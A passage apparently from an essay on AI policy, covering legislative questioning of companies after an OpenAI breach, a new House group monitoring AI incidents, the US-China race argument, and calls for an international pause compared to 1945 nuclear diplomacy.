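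Legislatures can also ask questions much faster than they can pass laws. The Australian committee questioned Kwon 26 days after OpenAI's email and less than two weeks after the public heard about the breach. OpenAI had taken longer than that to send the email after recording the incident. In Washington, a new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members plans to look into AI incidents as they happen and inform Congress. The group will depend on what companies choose to tell it unless Congress requires them to answer.

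One argument against restraint at home is that it would hand the lead to China. Trump told *60 Minutes* that "we're racing China, and that makes it worth the risk," though he also doubted that the risk was as real as people said. He estimated that China was one year behind. If that is correct, the United States could spend a month on an audit without losing its lead, and spending an afternoon on an incident report would make no difference to the race.

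A rival that didn't join a long pause or a ban, however, could catch up, so supporters of these measures usually want an international agreement. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and favors a temporary global pause, says that China is also worried about extinction and that it is premature to give up on international policy. Neither he nor Trump can be sure how China would respond to an American offer. Franck and his colleagues faced the same uncertainty about the Soviet Union in 1945, and their government used the bomb without first finding out whether an agreement was possible.
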